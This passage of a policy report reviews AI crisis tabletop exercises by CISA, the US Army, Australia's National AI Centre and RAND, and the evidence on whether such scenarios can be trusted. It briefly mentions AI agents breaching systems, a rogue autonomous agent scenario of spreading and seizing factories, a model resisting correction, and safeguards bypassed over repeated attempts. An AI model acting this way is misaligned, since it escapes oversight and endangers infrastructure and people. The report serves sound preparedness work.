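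All this applies to a fairly narrow kind of information. The hidden instructions in the invoice would probably count as a threat indicator, because they show how to defeat a control. If the agent had learned on its own to clear backlogs by resending payments, there would be no attacker to describe. The bank might still report its weak filter as a vulnerability, but a full account of how the agent learned to do this could fall outside the act. An imagined scenario about an unreleased model is even further from what Congress intended, and the antitrust exemption would hardly cover two developers who agreed to delay their models.

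Computers can pass on indicators and defensive measures in bulk, but a person has to read a scenario. Geltzer reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017.

Congress wrote the act to last ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods:

- It expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress revived it later that year, but only until 30 January 2026.
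- After a second brief lapse, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February 2026, which lasted until 30 September.
- In September 2026, Congress extended it again as part of a temporary funding bill, this time until 11 December.

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal of the law, which otherwise has bipartisan support. He wants the renewal to address concerns about free speech. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035 and add a legal definition of AI, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But the Senate had not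 begun to debate its own version. By 17 November, after the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) was describing the future of the whole bill as uncertain.

The associations argue that defenders can share quickly only if they are sure of the law. The act's lapse in autumn 2025 offers a rough test of this, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. But the gap was short and companies had good reason to expect Congress to close it, so this doesn't show that the act is unnecessary. A developer deciding whether to set up a permanent channel with its rivals would probably worry more about a law that might expire in December.

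### What falls outside

The playbook is voluntary, so a company that discovers an attack on its model can decide it is better off keeping quiet, and the playbook gives CISA no power to find out or object.

The playbook covers only cybersecurity and excludes risks to life, health, property and the environment, which are the harms that worry most people who write AI risk scenarios. A researcher who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would need another channel, as would a developer whose model had started to resist correction. In practice, the line between cybersecurity and other AI risks is hard to draw. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face. The victim of such a breach could report it as an ordinary break-in, but other developers would most want to know why the agents had done it.

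A more basic limit is that companies following the playbook are not expected to send CISA risk scenarios, although CISA used one to design it. They share facts about incidents that have happened and weaknesses they have found. The JCDC did publish one scenario of its own, and WaterISAC encouraged water utilities to reuse it in their exercises. This counts as sharing, but it went in one direction, and the notice does not record whether any utility reused the scenario.

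### The playbook after January 2025

CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, praised the checklist but called for additions to future versions. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook was published, CISA's page on the exercises still said that the agency "will incorporate" their lessons into a playbook. An outdated web page proves little by itself, but it suggests that the project was no longer getting much attention.

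CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, published in February 2026, reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had effectively closed a division that coordinated with businesses, foreign governments, and state and local authorities. People who had worked with the agency, many speaking anonymously, said its work with industry had suffered badly. Some organisations that used to turn to CISA now relied on industry alliances or consultants.

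This criticism is about CISA as a whole, not just the JCDC, and some interviewees were more hopeful. But it bears on the most credible benefit of the June exercise, which is that companies may have learned whom to call. If many of those contacts have since left, the companies may need to learn this again.

The government has sent mixed signals about rebuilding CISA. In June 2026, the White House proposed a 2027 budget that would cut the agency's funding by around $700 million and eliminate about 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability’* (2026). That same month, the homeland security secretary said the agency probably needed about 600 more people. By November, it had added more than 200 and expected over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). DiMolfetta's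 *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) reports that a new strategy gives CISA a year to review its capabilities.

The government has since opened a separate channel for software vulnerabilities, because AI systems now find them faster than people can sort through them. On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate how companies and agencies find, check and repair such flaws. Gold Eagle screens incoming reports and removes duplicates before CISA's existing disclosure system takes over, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

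Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle shares even less information about scenarios than the playbook does, since a report of a software flaw need not explain who would exploit it or what harm would follow. It also depends on the 2015 act, and industry associations told House leaders in July that a lapse in the act would put the whole programme at risk.

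### The Army's exercise with technology firms

The US Army has used a scenario for a more commercial purpose. On 27 April 2026, it hosted 14 senior cybersecurity executives at the Pentagon for half a day, from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, helped design and moderate the event.

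In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, changing its methods faster than human defenders can respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the executives had to identify existing AI tools that could help. They also had to deal with the Army's mix of old and new systems, which makes any single tool hard to install everywhere.

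CISA had asked its players what they would tell one another after an attack, whereas the Army asked companies what it should adopt. Those companies might sell the Army the products they recommended, so their executives had an obvious reason to agree that the threat moves too fast for human defenders. The Army seems to have been aware of this conflict of interest. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of its cyber command, said he took away 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product.

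The Army was also more definite than CISA about next steps, and intends to start pilots of promising tools within 30 to 90 days. This has some precedent, as an earlier exercise with about 15 chief executives in September 2025 led to a project with three strands of work, one of which supplies AI to units in the field. But all of this comes from the Army's own public affairs office, which has not published the 19 points, so other organisations facing the same kind of attack have little more than the outline of the scenario to learn from.

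### Exercises that any organisation can run

Both American agencies decided who would be in the room. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, has taken the opposite approach and published exercise packs that any organisation can download and run without outside help. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide for the person leading the session, presents three:

- A customer service chatbot saves time but begins to give people misleading information.
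- A recruitment tool that screens applicants raises suspicions of discrimination.
- A grant application written with generative AI contains inaccurate claims and citations.

Each exercise takes an hour and needs three to five people, none of whom has to be an AI expert. They first see the scenario on the day. After 20 minutes of briefing and discussion, the leader spends half an hour introducing injects, which are new developments that raise the pressure. The group then spends the last ten minutes agreeing what to do. The guide tells leaders to press for specifics. If somebody says they would check the policy, the leader should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The group should finish with no more than three priority problems and one to three actions that it could realistically make progress on within a few months.

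CISA's June exercise took over 200 hours of experts' time (more than 50 people for four hours each), not counting preparation. Five people can run an Australian exercise in five hours of combined time, so 200 hours would cover 40 sessions. The Australian packs also cover failures that ordinary organisations are likely to meet whether or not anyone attacks them, and CISA's playbook would leave out many of these.

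Their weakness is that organisations share very little knowledge with one another. The Centre supplies the same scenario to everyone and asks leaders not to change its core. Afterwards, the leader circulates a short summary of the risks and agreed actions, but the guide has no step for sending a copy to the Centre. If 100 companies discovered that nobody could switch off the chatbot without calling the vendor, the government might never hear about it. The vendor might not either, since the guide doesn't mention inviting it.

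## RAND's crisis exercises with American and European officials

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation based in the United States, runs tabletop exercises about AI crises serious enough to reach a president or prime minister. Unlike CISA's exercises, in which companies had to decide what to tell the authorities, most of RAND's have the authorities as players, who must decide what the country should do based on the information they have. The players often concluded that they had too little information and that the company that built the AI held much of what they needed.

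### The "Day After" method

RAND first developed its "Day After" method for other national security problems. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) apply it to AGI because they think AGI's effects could be so large and uncertain that the American government is unlikely to deal with it mainly through rules made in advance. They think policy will more likely develop through crises, and that a government can prepare for a crisis without knowing exactly what will cause it.

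RAND runs most of its AI exercises on a platform it calls Infinite Potential. Each session lasts two hours and usually has ten to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. The steps are:

1. Scenario: the organisers write a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Anything they don't mention stays as it is today, including the weaknesses in computer systems.
2. Roles: players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their department, but they don't have to imitate the person who runs it. In some sessions they speak as themselves.
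3. First turn: an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. They decide what they want to achieve, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and recommend one to the president.
4. Second turn: the crisis moves on, usually for the worse, and the expert briefs them again. They make a new recommendation and look back at their first one.
5. Backcasting: in some sessions, players also work backwards to what someone could have done to prevent the crisis or soften it.
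6. Notes: a notetaker records the discussion throughout, including needs that players imply without stating them.
7. After-action report: analysts compare the notes from several sessions with the same scenario and publish what they found.

The notetaker looks for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgement that the players' decisions depend on, a capability is something they wish they had, and a playbook is a plan they wish somebody had already written. If ministers played the payment case from the start of this report, a key issue might be whether anyone had attacked the bank. They would probably want a list of all the banks that use the same agent (a capability) and a procedure for switching the agents off without stopping legitimate payments (a playbook).

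In the second turn, players face the consequences of their first decision. Suppose the ministers blame a foreign state on Friday night and expel its diplomats. On Saturday they learn that the agent had re-sent the payments on its own. They now have a diplomatic crisis as well as a banking one, and they can see which piece of information would have prevented the diplomatic crisis.

Because sessions are short, RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups and see which concerns recur. Girven, a member of the team, wrote in October 2025 that it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. According to the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the exercises, the centre has now run hundreds of simulations. The drawback of the short format is that players get about an hour per turn,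 including the briefing, to make decisions that could start a war.

### A cyberattack with no known attacker

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories, and their goals are unknown.

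RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In every session, players wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best response to one suspect could rule out the best response to another. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter any Chinese action against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks.

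Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These "no-regret" options included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. They fell back on the homeland security department's list of critical sectors, which was too general for deciding what to unplug first. A shutdown would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. In two sessions, players worried about how built-in shutdown switches would affect security and civil rights. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, since software might not work on a machine the agents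 had already compromised.

Players proposed more drastic measures in the second turn. In all four sessions they wanted to attack the rogue agents, with options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a private diplomatic channel to China set up before any crisis. Players in two sessions could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

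Players predictably asked for better attribution, since the scenario withheld the attacker's identity. The more useful finding is that their responses to the different suspects were incompatible, which shows how harmful a wrong guess would be. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, which would better test whether this capability helps.

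Smith and colleagues count 50 participants across the four sessions, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Findings about what "participants" wanted therefore often reflect what policy analysts wanted. Some of the advice did come from people who knew the job, since the officials included former deputy secretaries and people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments. But 11 of the 17 officials were in the fourth session, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

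### Rivalry with China

Other scenarios focus on competition between states. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six sessions of one such scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

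The players first had to decide whether to believe the company, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China then advised speeding up American development or slowing down China's. Those who worried more about danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

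RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario begins with the discovery that a Chinese AI system is repairing software flaws at unprecedented speed. American spies had used those flaws to get into Chinese networks and are now losing their access. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and some evidence points to China. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players in the six sessions wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. They had little reliable information about how capable the system was, or even how far comparable American models had advanced.

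RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish genuine protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. They thought the Chinese messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. Among other measures, RAND recommends that the government learn more about frontier AI development and set up partnerships with developers before a crisis.

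### A pandemic and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's largest set of exercises using a single scenario, among those for which it gives a total number of players. The ten exercises involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI system helped create, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

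Players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security. Even so, their clear first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This resembles the no-regret options in Robot Insurgency. Early warning would also help in a natural pandemic, so a government could invest in it without settling how much AI adds to the danger.

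RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 economic games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The mix of players was different from that in the other exercises, with business and civil-society leaders joining former officials and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond.

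They also saw that if AI makes companies more productive with fewer employees, income tax revenue will fall just as more people need support. RAND therefore recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a fixed threshold. It also recommends trials of shorter working weeks, a universal basic income and national service. Players had no good answer to the competition with China, because the country could face unrest at home if it adopted AI quickly and lose economic and geopolitical ground if it adopted AI slowly.

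Many players feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI themselves instead of relying on what the companies report. It also recommends that they write playbooks for dealing with dominant companies, with measures ranging from exchanging information to emergency intervention.

For these reports, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from all 26 games, and people then checked the result. This is a practical way to handle so much material, but the summary gives few figures on how many players held each view. RAND has also published *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, a synthesis of 26 games on the loss of control over AI. One of its scenarios, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the economic report. Some games may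 therefore count towards both totals, so adding the totals could overstate the evidence.

### Three exercises in Europe

The European exercises of 2026 included more serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed these sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers a separate set of 17 sessions, held between October 2025 and February 2026, that took place in Europe or used European scenarios.

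The organisers based the scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio of Mila. Germany, the Netherlands and France all nominated people to its advisory panel. Because these governments already knew the report, officials probably found it harder to dismiss the crisis as science fiction.

Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, who played members of their country's cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use a frontier AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed the model and helped pay for it, so any action against the developer would mean admitting that the government's own oversight had failed. It would also damage a company the country considers a strategic asset.

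Officials spent a good deal of time debating whether they were facing a national crisis or an unusually bad week for the cybersecurity agency. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. In the payment case, a government could decide that the cabinet meets if the clearing system shuts out two banks on the same day, so that ministers would only have to debate what to do.

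The officials also didn't know how exposed their country's infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't tell which systems to protect first. They wanted national agencies to review this exposure systematically before a crisis. On public communication, they found that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. A hospital, for example, can do more with the name of a vulnerable program than with a statement that AI attacks are increasing.

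Officials debated whether to keep intelligence about the attacks within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries, a problem similar to the one the Traffic Light Protocol is meant to solve. A small group is less likely to leak, but the criminals could keep attacking countries outside it. Players also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

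RAND's summary combines the themes from all three sessions and doesn't identify differences between the countries. Such differences would be useful to know. French officials, for example, may have found it harder than the Dutch to imagine turning against a national champion, because France has a prominent AI developer, Mistral.

### What the second turn tests

In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, so the government can no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company. Some likely measures show how much changes:

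| Measure | Against misuse of FlowGPT | Against misuse of the open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend criminals' accounts | The developer can block them | Criminals can run their own copies without an account |
| Strengthen the safeguards | The developer can update the model for all users | Criminals can keep an old copy or remove the safeguards |
| Find out how criminals use the model | The developer can search its records | The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers |
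| Repair vulnerable systems | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Warn likely targets | They can take precautions | They can take precautions |

The second turn therefore tests whether the government has a plan that doesn't depend on controlling the model. Shamir and colleagues report that officials' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on important systems. Restrictions work only while somebody controls access, whereas simulated attacks can reveal weaknesses whichever model the criminals use.

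Restricting FlowGPT in the first turn could still be useful. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a rival needed another eight months to catch up, the restriction could give hospitals and power companies that time to repair their systems. The government would waste most of that advantage if it treated the restriction as the whole solution.

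A government might also regret acting too harshly. If it shut FlowGPT down completely and the open-weight rival appeared a month later, the criminals would switch to the rival. Security teams that had used FlowGPT to find flaws in their own systems would have lost a useful tool, and the country would have damaged its own company for very little benefit. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how soon a rival is likely to appear, which officials would struggle to estimate without good information about the state of AI development.

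### Why officials depended on the developer

In the European exercises, officials had no reliable way to judge for themselves how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on the developer's voluntary risk assessments and whatever else it chose to share. The developer had good reasons to make the risk look small, because it could lose customers, public money and perhaps the right to operate if it described the risk frankly.

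The developer's account could mislead ministers even if it were accurate. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stopped about 93% of single attempts would produce this result (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). A developer could accurately tell the cabinet that its safeguard stopped 93% of attacks, and ministers might find this reassuring unless somebody in the room knew to ask about repeated attempts by criminals.

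To check the claim, the government would need access to the model, records of how people had misused it, and staff who could design their own tests. Officials therefore wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and agreed channels through which developers would regularly give the government information. The fictional government had paid for FlowGPT but still had to rely on what the developer volunteered. Officials noted that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage. A ministry could, for example, make a grant conditional on the developer sharing test results and reporting serious misuse within a day.

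Customers other than governments could also make such demands. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, suggest that large purchasers, investors and insurers include safety in their terms for dealing with developers. Their report draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and published research. A bank that buys a payment agent could ask for the test results before signing the contract, when the vendor has most reason to provide them.

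These conditions would have less effect in the second turn, since an open-weight developer might be abroad and want nothing from the government. Technical capacity would still be useful, because anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. An open-weight model is therefore harder for a government to control than FlowGPT, but it may be easier to examine if the government employs people who know how.

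Some critics think Europe lacks this capacity in real life. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, an opinion piece from the policy institute CEPA, argues that Europe has the legal authority to supervise AI but no body that companies and security agencies trust to test sensitive frontier models. It contrasts this with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has secure testing processes and a close relationship with the United States.

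That institute also helped develop the exercises, so the organisers may have designed the scenario to show that governments need their own testers. The lack of a trustworthy assessment was probably part of the scenario from the start. If so, the exercises show what officials do without one, but they are little evidence of how often governments would be in that position.

The American exercises, which used quite different crises, give this finding some support. Players in Two Moonshots could not easily check a company's claim to have built AGI. Those in Robot Insurgency thought the government might need AI companies' help to analyse a rogue agent, because most of the experts work at those companies. The economic report also warns against relying on the companies' own reports. RAND designed all these exercises, so they don't independently confirm the finding, but they show that it doesn't depend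 on one cyberattack scenario.

### Who was missing

The company whose information mattered most generally had nobody at the table. RAND's descriptions of the players are rather broad, but none of those below specifically mentions AI developers:

| Exercises | Sessions | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Current and former officials, analysts from RAND and other research organisations |
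| Cyber Surprise | 6 | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former senior officials |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Senior officials, analysts, subject experts |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts, think-tank researchers |
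| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | Senior officials |

Some developers may have taken part without being identified as developers. Girven wrote that "industry leaders" and technologists had joined the first 52 sessions, and the business leaders in the economic games could have included people from AI companies. For Robot Insurgency, however, Smith and colleagues describe in detail how they chose participants, and they looked in government, universities and think tanks.

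There are good reasons to leave developers out: the exercises are meant to examine government decisions, and officials can speak more freely about overruling a company if its employees aren't listening. But when officials propose to block every criminal account by midnight, nobody present can say from experience whether a developer could do that. Developers also don't learn what a cabinet would ask for in a crisis, so they can't prepare answers. In CISA's June 2024 exercise, companies and agencies at least learned whom to call.

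RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier Day After exercises in which RAND had people from telecommunications and information-systems companies play alongside senior national security officials. In Canada, people from the AI industry took part in a full-day workshop on AI scenarios in spring 2025, held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on the discussions.

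A future European exercise could directly test the dependence on developers by having an employee of an AI developer play the head of FlowGPT's company. The organisers would give that player private facts about the model and let them choose what to disclose. The notetaker could then record which of the ministers' questions the player answered usefully and which they avoided.

The operators of hospitals, banks and power grids don't appear among the European players either, although officials wanted to protect their systems. Operators would know how long a repair takes and what happens to patients or customers in the meantime.

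### What governments did afterwards

RAND's accounts of these exercises don't identify any threshold, communication channel or crisis plan that a government adopted as a result. The Robot Insurgency report ends with plans to run more exercises and compare results across scenarios. The summary of the European exercises lists what officials thought governments should prepare, but doesn't name any ministry that has agreed to prepare it.

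This may be partly a matter of time, since RAND published the European findings only in July 2026. Governments also keep many crisis plans secret, so an official may have changed one without telling RAND. But CISA published a playbook within seven months of its first exercise, and the US Army set a deadline for starting pilots. Both ran their exercises to inform work they could carry out themselves, whereas somebody in government has to take responsibility for RAND's recommendations.

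If one of the three European countries adopts a plan, it may be hard to tell whether the exercise was the cause. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, December 2025), which Shamir co-wrote, had already called for a European preparedness plan. Officials could have got the idea from that paper, the exercise or a real cyberattack. The most convincing evidence would be a dated change to a crisis plan, along with an official's account of which problem in the exercise led to the change.

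## How far exercises and written scenarios can be trusted

People who praise an exercise or a written scenario may mean that it predicted events, that it changed what participants know or do, or that it improved the response to a later crisis. Each claim needs its own evidence. RAND's reports, for example, record what players thought they would need, which doesn't establish any of these claims.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

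Suppose an analyst tells the payment story in five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the steps before it have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Two vendors supply most banks | 80% | 80% |
| The banks cut their night staff | 80% | 64% |
| An agent sends stalled payments again | 80% | 51% |
| The duplicate filter misses them | 80% | 41% |
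| Nobody suspends the agent in time | 80% | 33% |

Multiplying the chances works only because each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If 80% were instead the overall chance of each step, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 80%, depending on how much the steps tend to occur together.

Adding a step to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing, because one event seems to explain the next. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the error of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

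They tested it on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

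One objection is that no forecaster saw both versions, so the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was perhaps too low. But this would still be a problem for anyone who reads scenarios, because the estimate depended on what the writer happened to mention. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their questions to provoke the error, so their results don't show how common it is in everyday judgement.

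They also warned that scenarios draw attention to outcomes with one obvious path and away from outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. If wages could arrive late in ten other, independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is higher than the 33% for the payment story, but a bank that had read only the story would probably spend its money on the duplicate filter.

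Rewording a question can reduce the error considerably. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they were asked about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11%. An analyst could ask how many of 100 banks will have stalled payments this year, and then how many of those will also have nobody on duty.

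### What imagining futures did to experts

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a method that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence by asking political experts to imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in a blog post, *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

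The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. It most affected "foxes" (Tetlock's term for open-minded experts who don't rely on one big theory) who specialised in the topic. This is awkward for people who run AI exercises, since they would want to invite open-minded specialists.

Caplan concludes that scenario consultants are themselves overconfident. That seems a fair criticism of their claims about forecasting, although two topics are a narrow basis for judging every use of scenarios. Part of the problem is easy to correct. *Better forecasting*, a set of online notes, describes later training in which forecasters learned to develop scenarios and to check that their probabilities added up to 100%. Forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either scenarios or probability, and the notes describe the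 programme as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Checking the total can't remove the whole effect, because forecasters can still assign too much probability to a vivid outcome and too little to a dull one.

Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to help people consider more possibilities, not to forecast. In their list of techniques, Koessler and Schuett class scenario analysis as a way to identify risks and recommend other methods, such as the Delphi study, for estimating how likely those risks are. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible.

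The reply is right about what scenarios do well, but it gives the reader little protection. An official who can fund only one programme must choose which future to prepare for, and that choice implies a view of how likely each future is, even if nobody writes down a probability. It would be safer for one group to write the scenarios and for another, which hasn't spent a day imagining them, to estimate how likely they are.

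### What recurred in 43 games about AI competition

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), four teams typically play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. The creators also made an online version but found in-person games more instructive.

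The designers, from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities, wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions about how AI might develop. The project now has five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 12 patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between teams were destabilising. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to make robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Some of these patterns resemble AI 2027, in which a stolen model keeps a Chinese company close behind its American rival.

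These patterns are useful hypotheses, but they don't show how a real race would go. The players were not a representative sample of the ministers and executives they portrayed, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues name selection bias as a limitation. They also acknowledge bias among the facilitators, who both ran the games and supplied the observations about them. The facilitators believed the game taught players about the complexity of AI governance, but they based this on their impressions rather than a test.

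Game designers, like scenario writers, build in their own assumptions. If they believe that careless competition leads to disaster, another 43 games under their rules would probably produce the same lesson. The organisers could learn more by changing one assumption, such as how easily countries can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and comparing the results.

### What participants learn

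Researchers in emergency medicine have studied more directly whether tabletop exercises teach people anything. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies from nine countries. The exercises dealt with disasters in which many casualties need help before they reach hospital. The studies that reported participant numbers had between 12 and 230.

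The review sorts the results using the Kirkpatrick model, a standard way to evaluate training, and adds a category for performance during the exercise. One study could measure several kinds of result.

| What researchers measured | Studies, out of 13 | An equivalent in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 10 | Bank staff say the session was useful |
| Learning | 10 | They do better in a quiz on who may suspend the agent |
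| Performance during the exercise | 8 | They suspend the imaginary agent within ten minutes |
| Behaviour at work | 2 | An operator follows the procedure during a real fault |
| Results for the organisation or the public | 3 | Fewer people get their wages late |

Only one of the 13 was a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives which training. It involved 83 paramedic students in Thailand and measured, among other things, how they performed triage (deciding whom to treat first). The researchers tested the students' knowledge again a week later, the only delayed knowledge test in the review, but months or years may pass between an exercise and a disaster.

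Other studies compare participants before and after an exercise, usually without a control group. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-hour session for 18 trainee emergency doctors in the United States. Their average score on a knowledge test rose only from 63% to 64%, while their self-reported confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Everyone who answered the final survey considered the exercise an effective way to teach.

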